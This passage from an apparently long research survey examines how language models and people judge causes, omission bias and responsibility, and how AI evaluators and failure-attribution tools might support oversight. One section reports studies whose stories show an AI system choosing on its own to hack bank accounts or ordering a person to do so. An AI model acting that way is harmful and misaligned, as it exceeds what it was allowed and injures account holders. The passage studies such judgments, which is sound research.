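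When several events are all needed for an outcome, the rules treat breaking a norm as enough for a "yes", which builds in something like abnormal inflation. When either event is enough, the model must interpret the violation itself, and it does so inconsistently. In the motion-detector story, it judged Billy, who had been told to stay away, and Suzy equally responsible, and answered that Billy was a cause. In a story where any one of three customers' orders was enough for a coffee shop to make a profit, it judged the customer who ordered unexpectedly no more responsible than the others, and answered that he was not a cause.

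Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 1,093 questions. The table shows the percentage of its answers that matched the answer most people gave. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| | Direct question | Told to think step by step | HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 62.5 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 59.4 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 65.4 | 70.5 |
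| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | – | 69.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0 | – | 67.2 |

The correct answer was "yes" to 53.8 per cent of the questions, so the reasoning models on their own barely beat a program that always says yes. Four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged 65.75 per cent. The human score is low because the correct answer is whatever the majority said, so when opinion splits 51 to 49, anyone who sides with the 49 per cent counts as wrong. A system that beats the average person on this test is better at predicting the majority's answer, but not necessarily better at judging causes.

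The test also favours HCR-Reasoner. GPT-4o wrote 930 of the 1,093 questions by moving older stories into new settings, and nobody asked people about the new versions. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that their rules, when given the right facts, produced the expected answer to every rewritten story. These stories can therefore reveal a model's mistakes about the facts but not mistakes in the rules. The older set of questions is a fairer test because its answers came from experiments with people. On the 141 of these about causes, HCR-Reasoner raised the models' scores by 3 to 16 points.

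The fixed rules account for most of the improvement. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out all the properties but then chose its own answer, it scored 60.9 per cent, lower than when it answered directly. In MoCa, too, an older OpenAI model identified the factors in the causal stories with 85.5 per cent accuracy after seeing a few examples. Models can often tell that someone broke a rule, but they don't give the violation the weight that people do.

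There appears to be no published test of the norm effect or of abnormal inflation on any model released in 2026. The models in MoCa date from 2023 or earlier, and Zhang and colleagues' from 2023 to 2025, so it is unclear whether the newest models have moved closer to people's judgments or further from them. The experiment would be easy to run with new stories, each written in the four versions that Icard and colleagues used, and people's ratings of each version. The stories should be new because the old ones have been public for years, and models may have been trained on them and the results.

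### Estimating the probability of a hidden cause

Rain and a sprinkler can each make a lawn wet. If you see a wet lawn and then learn that the sprinkler was on, you should become less confident that it rained. Psychologists call this explaining away. If you haven't seen the lawn, learning that the sprinkler was on shouldn't change your belief about the rain, provided the two are independent. People reliably explain away too little and let one cause affect their belief in the other when it shouldn't.

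Hanna Dettki and her colleagues gave language models questions that 48 students had answered in an earlier study. Each question describes two independent causes of one effect, in a story about the economy, society or the weather, and asks for a probability from 0 to 100. In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and Claude explained away, but GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro did not. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, a later, larger study of more than 20 models, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) report that the models' answers correlated with people's at up to about 0.85, but that most of the models did not share the two human biases. In *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, a related study of 30 models, Dettki (2025) found that 24 explained away more than people did.

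A correlation of 0.85 can go with such different reasoning because it measures whether two sets of answers rise and fall together, and both people and models think the effect more likely when more of its causes are present. The researchers fitted everyone's answers with a formula:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m₁) × (1 − m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the strengths of the two causes, and an absent cause drops out of the formula. The probability that unmentioned causes produce the effect is b. The models that explained away most had a low b and high strengths, while those that explained away little had a high b and low strengths. The table uses illustrative values from each range, with each cause present half the time.

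| | b = 0.05, strengths 0.9 | b = 0.3, strengths 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the effect with no cause | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| With one cause | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| With both causes | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Belief in one cause, given the effect and no other cause | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Belief in one cause, given the effect and the other cause | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Explaining away (the drop in belief) | 0.43 | 0.12 |

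Both columns put the first three rows in the same order, so their rank correlation across those rows would be 1. But learning about the second cause changes belief in the first a lot in one column and only a little in the other. The students' belief dropped by about 0.1.

Some of the human "bias" may therefore be a sensible allowance for causes the story left out. The prompts didn't say whether to consider unmentioned causes, and most models treated the stated causes as nearly the whole story. This works well for puzzles, but Dettki, Wu and Rehder warn that it may fail where uncertainty is part of the situation. For example, an evaluator using an incomplete log to work out how a folder was deleted ought to consider that a program missing from the log may have deleted it. Allowing for unmentioned causes doesn't justify the other human error, though, because the two causes stay independent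 in this formula whatever the value of b.

### Seeing a cause in a coincidence

If 40 of 100 patients who take a pill recover, and so do 40 of 100 who don't, these figures give no reason to think the pill works. For *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 medical scenarios of this kind, each a list of 20 to 100 patients, and asked three models how effective the treatment was. The right answer was 0 out of 100. GPT-4o-mini's answers averaged 75.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 40.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 33.1. GPT-4o-mini never answered 0, and Gemini did so about a fifth of the time. The models rated invented drugs no lower than real ones, so they weren't relying on what they had read about the real drugs.

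People also see causes in data like these, but Carro and colleagues ran no human participants, so their study can't show whether the models did better or worse than people. They also point out that models may avoid the ends of a scale, and then any error would look like a belief that the drug works. They did not ask the models to reason before answering.

A study of newer models suggests that their caution about causal claims depends heavily on what the prompt asks for. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) six scenarios in which organisations' adoption of generative AI was associated with some outcome, but the evidence could not show that one had caused the other. When the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, each model withheld a causal judgment in 92 to 100 per cent of its answers. When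 it asked for practical advice about the same figures, each model did so in 7 to 18 per cent. Only one of the 200 answers to prompts that asked for a concrete recommendation, or for reasons to support one, withheld a causal judgment. After a follow-up that asked the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships", they became cautious again in at least 71 per cent of cases.

So these models could tell a correlation from a cause, but usually didn't mention the difference to someone who wanted advice. Okumura suggests that training models to be helpful may have caused this. The study didn't test people, and human consultants might do the same. Carro and colleagues had also given their models a practical role, as a doctor in a hospital or a medical researcher, which may have contributed to the models' high ratings.

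### Omission bias in moral advice

Models also give moral advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave several models 22 dilemmas that they also gave to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias and also found that most of the models tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could reverse their advice. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, people showed no such tendency. Comparing models before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, suggested that it was the likely source of both biases.

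Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured omission bias with a larger set of 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a deer is badly injured. In the first version, your friend is waiting for your word to put it down, and the question is whether you will have your friend do it. In the second, your friend will put it down unless you intervene, and the question is whether you will stop your friend. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes and then no. Someone who answers no to both leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second, which the paper counts as omission bias. Answering yes to both is "action bias".

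| | No to both | Yes to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Within each family, the larger model showed less omission bias. Gemini 2.0 Flash has the best figure in the first column, but it was less consistent than the largest Llama because it often answered yes to both questions. Lee and colleagues kept only the scenarios on which five simulated philosophers disagreed, so these rates don't describe everyday dilemmas. The eight models they tested answered no to both questions about 30 per cent of the time on these scenarios, compared with about 17 per cent on a random sample of all 657.

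The measure also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a tendency to say "no", because "no" means doing nothing in both versions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found both tendencies in models, so some of the omission bias in the table may reflect a tendency to say "no". Adding a question such as "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means doing nothing, would help to separate the two.

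### Answering at once or step by step

People in these experiments mostly give quick ratings, while a language model can answer at once or write out its reasoning first. The effect of reasoning depends on the task. On Dettki's probability questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answers had a correlation with people's of about 0.34 when it answered directly and 0.85 when it reasoned first. The best models reached 0.85 without reasoning. Reasoning also made many models less sensitive to irrelevant sentences in the prompt.

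On causal selection, telling GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step made no consistent difference to their scores. The two reasoning models did worse than the others without added rules and improved the most when HCR-Reasoner gave them rules to follow. This makes sense if reasoning mainly helps a model work out what follows from the information it has. A model can infer the odds of rain from facts about lawns and sprinklers, but it can't deduce from the merry-go-round story that Billy counts as the cause and Suzy doesn't. A model that reasons carefully about that story may correctly conclude that both children were necessary, and so disagree with most people.

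Lee and colleagues found that prompting models to consider moral principles before answering the moral dilemmas reduced omission bias and made the models more consistent. In some cases, though, the models also began to answer yes to both questions more often, so a bias toward answering yes partly replaced the omission bias.

Even trivial changes to a prompt can alter a model's moral judgments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' judgments shifted when the options were relabelled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about those judgments could not be upheld. Two companies using the same model as an evaluator could therefore get different verdicts on the same deleted folder because one asked for an immediate yes or no and the other asked for reasons first.

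## Should an AI evaluator copy human causal judgments or correct them?

Language models don't reliably judge causes as people do. A company could bring an evaluator closer to people by training it on their ratings or by adding fixed rules, as HCR-Reasoner does. Or the company could have the evaluator calculate what would have happened otherwise, regardless of how people would judge the case. Which is better depends on what people's causal judgments are good for.

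### Why copying makes sense

In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe argue that singling out the abnormal event as the cause shows people what to change. Suppose a journal sends a paper to a reviewer who rejects it for using the word "and" more than three times on a page. The paper would have been accepted if it had gone to a different reviewer or if its authors had avoided the word. But only a different reviewer is worth seeking for the next paper, because hardly any reviewers object to the word. When people name the choice of reviewer as the cause, they pick the remedy that will work again.

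Rule-breaking can be common, so singling it out as a cause needs a different justification. The department could have prevented the pen shortage by making the professor obey the rule or by making the assistant go without, but the second would penalize the assistant for the professor's misconduct. In another of Hitchcock and Knobe's stories, a machine short-circuits when a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time, and only the black wire is supposed to touch it. Participants rated the red wire as more of a cause than the black one (4.9 versus 2.7 out of 7). An electrician could also prevent the fault by moving the black wire, but other parts of the machine may depend on where that wire is, which is a further reason to focus on the red one.

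The argument also applies to good outcomes. An intern needs signatures from a pharmacist and a doctor before he can give a patient a drug. The pharmacist signs as usual. The doctor also signs, although hospital policy forbids the drug for this illness, and the patient recovers. Participants rated the doctor's decision as more of a cause of the recovery than the pharmacist's (3.9 against 2.5). If the hospital wanted more patients to get the drug, encouraging pharmacists to sign would achieve little, because they already do. Hitchcock and Knobe don't claim that people think about remedies when they judge causes, and they concede that judging causes this way will sometimes lead people to miss the best remedy.

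In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues tested whether people choose explanations that help a listener decide what to do. They recruited 590 people for an imaginary game show with two switches, a blue one that comes on 80 per cent of the time and an orange one that comes on 20 per cent of the time. In one version, the team scores a point when both come on. Both do, and a teammate who doesn't know the odds asks why they scored. In the next round she can turn on one switch by hand. If she chooses orange, the team scores whenever blue comes on, which is 80 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if she chooses blue. A participant who answers "because the orange switch turned on" therefore points her to the better choice.

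The researchers varied whether the team won or lost points, whether it took one switch or two, and what the teammate could do. People's explanations correlated at 0.61 with a model in which speakers try only to be useful, and at 0.47 with one in which they try only to be accurate. The accuracy model did worse because both switches had contributed, which gave an accurate speaker no reason to prefer either. But the participants had themselves just chosen a switch to change, so they may already have been thinking about remedies.

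Listeners also draw conclusions from the cause a speaker names. According to *Learning from explanations* (Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg), someone who hears that a fire happened because of a lit match can learn how normal the match was. If an evaluator ignored this and reported that the server crashed because Program B downloaded a file, an engineer might wrongly conclude that B's download was unusual. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) derives some of the effects of norms on causal judgment from a theory of what explanations do for a listener. If this theory is right, an evaluator has a reason to copy human causal judgments when it explains something to people, but not necessarily when it calculates.

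Law offers another, limited reason to copy human causal judgments, since courts have said that "cause" should have its ordinary meaning. In *Burrage*, the Supreme Court consulted ordinary usage and arrived at the but-for test, although selling heroin was plainly a crime. The case supports copying people's sense of whether an event was a cause at all, but not their tendency to single out a rule-breaker when they choose among several causes.

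People also need to be able to argue with a verdict. An evaluator that ignored duties and treated every failure to act alike would name an employee as a cause of a bad deletion, along with everyone else who didn't stop it. She couldn't argue that checking deletions was someone else's job, because the verdict didn't depend on anyone's duties.

### Errors that a copy would inherit

An evaluator trained on people's ratings would also learn their mistakes. In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, people tended to hold a badly tied knot against a man whose rubbish caught fire until they could compare him with a man who had broken no rule. The evaluator would make the same mistake, and it would seldom have that comparison because it usually judges one record at a time. A human reviewer who shares the bias would find the verdict natural and see no reason to contest it, so the mistake may be harder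 to correct than one that produces a strange verdict.

An evaluator that copies human causal judgments also has to copy some particular group's judgments. *Cause and Norm* describes an experiment in which people who opposed abortion and people who supported the right to it gave different causal judgments about acts intended to kill a fetus. A company that trained an evaluator on average ratings would be taking a position on such questions without discussing it.

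An evaluator that copied people's omission bias would underestimate harm from inaction. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the overheating server burns out and stays down for a week, or 168 hours. Leaving it on then loses 3.36 hours of service on average, while shutting it down loses one hour, so a gate should approve the shutdown. A gate that gave harm from inaction a quarter of its proper weight would estimate the loss from waiting at 0.84 hours and reject the shutdown. A company may have good reason to want an agent to act only when the benefit is clear, for example because a person can still step in while the agent waits. It can require the expected benefit to exceed an explicit margin, which people can see and change, without altering the estimate of harm.

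A norm-sensitive score also gives little weight to a harmful act that is common and permitted. In the download example, the crash required both Program A's and Program B's downloads, yet the effect-size and necessity-sufficiency models both scored B below 0.2 and A above 0.9. These scores would be the same if B's download took up 95 per cent of the server's capacity and A's took up 6 per cent, because the formulas include only how normal each download is and the rule that the crash needs both. An engineer who read only the scores would investigate the small download and ignore the large one. If the company then lifted its ban on A, raising A's prior to 0.9, B's scores would rise to 0.69 and 0.91, even though B's behaviour had not changed.

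Whether A is still the better thing to change, as a defender of copying could argue, depends on what the company can do, as the game show illustrates. The table gives Kirfel and colleagues' calculation of the chance of avoiding a lost point when the team loses one only if both switches come on.

| What the teammate can do | She acts on the rare switch | She acts on the common switch |
|---|---|---|
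| Turn a switch off | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lower its chance of coming on by 20 points | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Lower its chance of coming on to 10 per cent | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The abnormal event is the better target only in the second row, and it isn't the better target for the server either. If the priors are also the real frequencies, the server crashes on 9 per cent of days. Restricting A to 5 per cent of days would halve this to 4.5 per cent, while restricting B to 5 per cent of days would cut it to 0.5 per cent. So Hitchcock and Knobe's argument supports a useful rule of thumb for someone who doesn't have the numbers, but an evaluator may have them.

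### What each task needs

Much of this disagreement disappears once we ask what the evaluator is for. A gate that predicts harm before an action needs to know how likely each outcome is with and without the action, and how bad each outcome would be. A rule can be evidence about those likelihoods. If the company bars A from downloading at a certain hour, a gate assessing B's download can treat A as likely to be idle, unless the logs show that A ignores the rule as the professors did. Norms may also affect the default that formal definitions of harm require, because what a customer could expect depends partly on what the company owes her. Apart from these effects, a forbidden download and a permitted one with the same consequences should get the same harm estimate.

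People's judgments about future causes are a poor model for a gate. Henne and colleagues found that broken rules sway these judgments too, whether or not the objects involved seem like agents. But they asked what "will cause" a ball to reach a goal, which assumes that the ball will get there, while a gate has to estimate whether an outcome will happen.

An evaluator looking for something to repair needs to know how much each possible change would reduce future failures and what drawbacks it would have. Norms help it estimate the drawbacks, because restoring a part to its designed state seldom disrupts anything else, whereas changing a part that works as designed may. Hitchcock and Knobe mention a related proposal by the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that the cause of an accident is whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. On this approach, B is the right target if its download would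 be easy to shrink, even though B broke no rule.

If an explanation is meant to help people fix something, a company can test it by seeing what people do with it. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues) did this with directions instead of causes. Fifty people wrote messages to guide a partner to hidden treasure on 24 maps. A language model turned each message into a plan, and a simulated player followed it. Real players took paths about 7.7 steps shorter with messages than without, and the messages that had worked best in simulation helped them most. Message length was a poor predictor of how helpful people found a message. Repairing a server is harder than navigating a small map, but the same test would show whether "A caused the crash" helps an engineer more than a list of everything necessary for the crash.

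Norms matter most when an evaluator judges responsibility. To decide whether someone should answer for a harm, it needs to know what her duties were, what she knew and whether her conduct made a difference. To exclude irrelevant rules, it can check whether the harm would still have happened if she had followed the rule and everything else had stayed the same. If a rollerblader without a required helmet runs into a pedestrian, she would have hit him with the helmet on too, so the violation shouldn't count towards his injury.

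This check isn't enough on its own. If Zoe had obeyed her company's rule about morning logins, the computer would not have sent its stray email, but the rule was meant to keep someone free to answer the phones. An evaluator would also have to work out what the rule was for. People may disagree about that, so a person should be able to see and dispute the evaluator's answer.

Copying human causal judgments does the most harm in training signals, which should measure how much worse an agent's action made things. Suppose A downloads on one day in ten and B on nine days in ten, independently of each other, and each crash causes 100 minutes of downtime. After a crash, one company deducts 100 points for each download that was necessary for it. Another multiplies that penalty by the effect-size score.

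| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Average downtime that one download adds | 90 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Average penalty per download, but-for | 90 | 10 |
| Average penalty per download, scaled by the score | 85 | 1 |

The scaled penalty is about right for A but about ten times too small for B, because it counts the rarity of A's downloads twice. B already gets few penalties because crashes are rare, and the score then shrinks each one. The problem is worse when either download is enough to crash the server. The necessity-sufficiency model then gives A a score of 0.90 if the download is permitted and 0.10 if it is forbidden, so an evaluator that copied abnormal deflation from human judgments would punish A less when it broke the rule than when it didn't. A causal score also applies only when harm follows, so an agent that broke a rule without causing harm would learn nothing. A company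 that wants its agents to obey rules should therefore penalise violations separately.

The plain but-for test fails here as it did for the two fires. If both programs download every day and either is enough for a crash, each gets a penalty of 0. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that handles such interactions with Shapley values, which average the difference each step makes over every order in which the steps could be added. In this case, each program would get half of the 100 points.

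### Finding the step that broke the run

Developers already use counterfactual verdicts of this kind to repair multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents divide up a task. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the problem of finding the responsible agent and step in a failed run a formal definition:

decisive error = the earliest mistaken step t such that the run failed, but would have succeeded with step t corrected

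*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a system must count the films that appear in two rankings. At step 12, one agent correctly retrieves a ranking that includes *Demon Slayer*. At step 16, another agent leaves that film out of its comparison, and at step 19 the system answers five instead of six. Someone could have corrected the answer at step 19, but the earliest mistake that mattered was at step 16.

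This definition assumes norms of proper functioning, since only a mistake can be a decisive error. A step that worked as designed doesn't qualify, however much the failure depended on it, so the definition would also exclude Program B. That makes sense if the developer wants to find a faulty agent, but it will miss a faulty design. The definition also picks the earliest mistake, whereas many people named the later of two logins as the cause when nobody had broken a rule.

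Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When from 184 failures in 127 systems to test whether language models can find decisive errors. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels before discussing them. GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2 per cent when it read the log one step at a time. It almost never found the right step in the longest logs.

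Newer systems do much better. Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, maps which steps used results from which other steps, then traces how errors spread. They tested it on the original dataset and on 300 runs from a later one, Who&When Pro. The table compares DeFA with the best simple method for each column, using the model GLM-5.2.

| | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best simple method | 62.5% | 31.5% |
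| Who&When, DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, best simple method | 67.4% | 69.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

These results come from DeFA's own developers. They also fed its diagnoses into a system that writes instructions for agents, which raised the agents' accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points. For repairing agents, that improvement matters more than whether the diagnoses agree with the labels.

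The simple methods found the right step more than twice as often on the newer dataset, perhaps because its errors were planted and are easier to spot than natural ones. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's makers planted an error in a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. The original labels may also be less certain than they look, because experts chose them by reading logs.

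*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for that second possibility. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had led to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16.2 per cent and only one expert marked 56.1 per cent. In one example, one analyst expects the agents to search the web first and another thinks it acceptable to start by writing code, so they disagree about which step went wrong. In, Kim and colleagues conclude that language models had done badly on Who&When because it accepted only one answer, and they show that the models' rankings of steps match the experts' far better than random rankings do. But agreeing with experts doesn't show that correcting a step would have saved the run, and the experts didn't check this either.

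Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers should run the alternative instead of imagining it, because someone who reads a finished log can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it. They propose restoring the system to the moment in question, changing one thing in the history the agent sees, and letting the agent continue.

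The researchers' own test shows that restoring a saved state exactly is harder than it sounds. They saved and restored 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies seemed identical to the originals, but 9 of them behaved differently from the original run when tools seldom failed, and 20 did when tools failed more often. The saved copies left out the computer's place in its sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. The final score was the same every time, so a developer who checked only the scores would have missed the differences. The test used a fixed script instead of a language model, so it doesn't show how much such differences would change a real agent's behaviour.

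### Reporting the answers separately

An evaluator could avoid choosing between copying and correcting by giving separate answers about dependence, rules and harm. For the crash that needed both downloads, its report might look like this:

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Would the server have stayed up without this download? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the download break a rule? | Yes | No |
| Would keeping the rule have prevented the crash? | Yes | No rule broken |
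| How much service did customers lose, compared with no download? | 100 minutes | 100 minutes |

An engineer could read the first row, a manager deciding who should be held responsible for the crash could read the first three, and a training program could use the first and last. The report would need an extra line in cases of overdetermination and preemption. If either download alone would have crashed the server, the first row would be "no" for both programs, and the evaluator would have to add that the server would have kept running if neither had downloaded. For the folder that a clean-up was about to delete, the evaluator would have to state what it assumed about the clean-up.

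Users may merge the answers anyway. A manager who sees that A broke a rule may decide that A caused the crash and stop reading. The experiments on silly rules make this plausible, since their participants also had all the facts. Nobody appears to have tested whether people keep an evaluator's separate answers apart.

Two earlier results suggest that the layout could help. A side-by-side comparison led most people to disregard irrelevant rules, which is a reason to put the third row of the table next to the second. In the billiard-ball experiments, people's causal ratings followed their counterfactual answers more closely when they gave those answers first, which is a reason to put dependence at the top. But those participants gave the counterfactual answers themselves, and reading a machine's answer may not have the same effect. A better layout also would not remove the effect of relevant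 rules, which most people think should count.

Some merging of the separate answers is unavoidable, because a gate must either allow an action or stop it. Someone has to decide how many minutes of lost service an action must prevent to justify breaking a rule. A single causal score hides that exchange rate in the ratings the evaluator learned from, whereas the company has to write it down if the answers are separate. An employee who disagrees with a verdict can then say whether she disputes the facts, the rule or the rate.

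## What happens to trust and oversight when an evaluator and people disagree?

An employee will dispute an evaluator's verdict only if it looks wrong to her. That depends partly on how she judges harm involving machines, and people don't judge machines quite as they judge one another. They may reject sound verdicts from an evaluator that ignores this difference and accept unsound verdicts from one that copies it.

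### When an AI hacks a bank

The studies of instigators and executors used only human characters, so they didn't test how people judge a customer and the AI agent she instructs. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of this question, with participants in the UK and the US. In every story, someone or something hacks bank accounts and the account holders lose money. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much each party caused the losses and how much it was to blame. They also answered questions about foresight and about what would have happened otherwise.

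In the first study, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides on its own to hack the accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 and the user 42.2. Later studies changed who chose the hacking, and then swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instruction and a person carried it out. The table lists the average causal ratings.

| | Gave the instruction | Did the hacking |
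|---|---|---|
| A person orders an AI to hack | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| An AI orders a person to hack | 56.3 | 84.4 |
| A person asks an AI for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| An AI asks a person for money, and the person chooses hacking | 27.4 | 92.7 |

An AI that followed a criminal order got a lower rating than the person who gave the order, which reverses how people rated Adam and Ben. An AI that chose the crime itself got a higher rating than the user. But in both roles, a person got a higher rating than an AI that did the same thing.

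The but-for test can't explain the gap in the first row, because participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without the user (24.0 out of 100) and without the AI (21.8). Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse an order, though they did not ask participants about this directly. Freedom can't fully explain the gap, because an AI that chose both its goal and its method scored 78.1, no higher than one that chose only the method, and its user still scored 48.0.

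Participants also saw the company that built the AI as a major cause once the story mentioned it. It made little difference whether the company had ignored tests showing that the system could attack banks or had never run them. Mentioning the company left participants' ratings of the AI largely unchanged but lowered their ratings of the user, especially when the user had asked only for money.

The user's rating also fell, from 50.9 to 25.0, when the story described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user had done the same thing in both versions, and participants did not have to divide a fixed total among the causes. So an evaluator that lists every component of an AI system in its report may make the user look like less of a cause, even though the facts about her are the same.

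### Crashes that a better driver might have avoided

People are often harder on self-driving cars than on human drivers. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2023) examines accidents that were not the self-driving car's fault. Participants noticed that the human occupant was not in control and, without prompting, imagined that she would have avoided the accident if she had been more in control. They then judged the car's maker more liable than either the maker or the driver of an ordinary car.

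Like the viewers of the billiard balls, these people compared what happened with what might have happened, but they imagined a driver who reacts well in place of the machine, rather than an average driver. An evaluator could use accident records to estimate how often human drivers avoid that kind of crash. If few of them do, it should clear the car, and many reviewers would probably find that verdict hard to accept. People who distrusted self-driving cars were more likely to imagine a driver who reacts well, so the reviewers who trust machines least may find the verdict hardest to accept.

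Legal experience doesn't seem to remove the difference. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich found that trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving car than to a human driver for the same accident. In a second study, judges treated an identical injury as more serious when a self-driving car had caused it. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the researchers defend the harsher view of fault. They argue that a self-driving car's accident results from bad planning by a team of experts, while a human driver's results from ordinary inattention, and that people rightly expect more of the experts. They attribute the harsher view of the injury to animosity towards a new technology. A reviewer's disagreement with an evaluator could likewise combine a fair standard with a prejudice.

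Studies conflict on whom people blame when a person and a car share control. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis) describes a study in which people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more than the driver. *Semi-Autonomous Cars* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development) describes a study of almost 5,000 people who blamed the human more, whether the human was the main driver or the backup. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) reports that people blame such drivers even for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided because nobody can stay alert enough to take over at once when the automation fails.

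*完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属* ("Responsibility for accidents involving fully automated vehicles") reports that participants from China and South Korea held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than the passengers of ordinary taxis. Participants expected the occupants to foresee what using a driverless car might lead to, though they did not think the occupants had more control. A company that wants its evaluator to match human judgment would therefore have to decide which of these patterns to match.

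### A commute shared with an AI

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg tested counterfactual reasoning about such teams more closely. In their animations, a woman and an AI take turns driving her to work across a small grid of streets. She knows which roads are closed but not where traffic has built up, while the AI knows about the traffic but not the closures. At some point the AI asks whether they should switch drivers, and she decides. They arrive late in all 16 animations. Fifty participants rated how responsible the woman and the AI each were, from 0 to 100.

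The animations came in pairs that showed the same drive and the same decisions. They differed only in whether one spot had heavy traffic, which determined whether the other choice of driver would have got them there on time. Participants held the woman about 6.5 points more responsible when the other choice would have worked, but the plausible range for this difference was −0.75 to 13.8, so it may be zero.

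The researchers predicted the woman's responsibility with a formula:

responsibility = α₁ + α₂E + α₃S + α₄(E × S)

E is how much one would have expected her to make the other choice, given what she knew. S is the probability that they would have arrived on time if she had. The αs are weights that the researchers estimated from the ratings. The formula's predictions correlated with the average ratings she received at 0.83, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model that counted only how long she drove. E alone predicted the ratings nearly as well as the full formula, while S alone predicted them worst of the six models. Participants seem to have cared more about whether her decision was reasonable at the time than about how the alternative would have turned out.

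For the AI, the simpler model did better. People's average ratings of its responsibility had a correlation of 0.96 with the time it spent driving and 0.64 with a model based on what would have happened without it, although the ratings varied little across the animations. People differed in how they judged the woman, with time spent driving best predicting the ratings of 21 of the 50 people and the full formula best predicting those of only 3. The harm was a late arrival in a cartoon, so the results may not extend to a deleted folder, let alone an injury. They suggest that a reviewer might accept "it would have happened anyway" as an excuse for a colleague and still judge an AI agent by how much it did.

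### Trusting a judge that weighs things differently

Language models show a similar habit when they judge others. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues asked ten models from three companies to assign responsibility to partners in a joint task. People judge partners by effort, meaning how hard each tried and could have tried, but the models relied mainly on force, meaning how much each partner actually did. Suppose two people drop a sofa. The stronger one was hardly trying but lifted more than the weaker one, who was straining. People would tend to fault the stronger one, while a judge that considered only force would presumably fault the weaker one. The models differed from people when the task failed but not when it succeeded, which matters because evaluators mostly examine failures.

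A reviewer who saw several such verdicts might reasonably stop trusting the evaluator, even on questions it judges better than she does. Research on self-driving car crashes hints at this. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports that people blamed self-driving cars more and trusted them less in five of six accident scenarios. De Freitas and colleagues found that people who already distrusted such cars were more willing to blame their makers. Distrust and harsh judgment could therefore reinforce each other. But these studies measured trust in a machine that drives, and people may apply different standards to one that only gives an opinion on what somebody else did.

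### Three ways for oversight to fail

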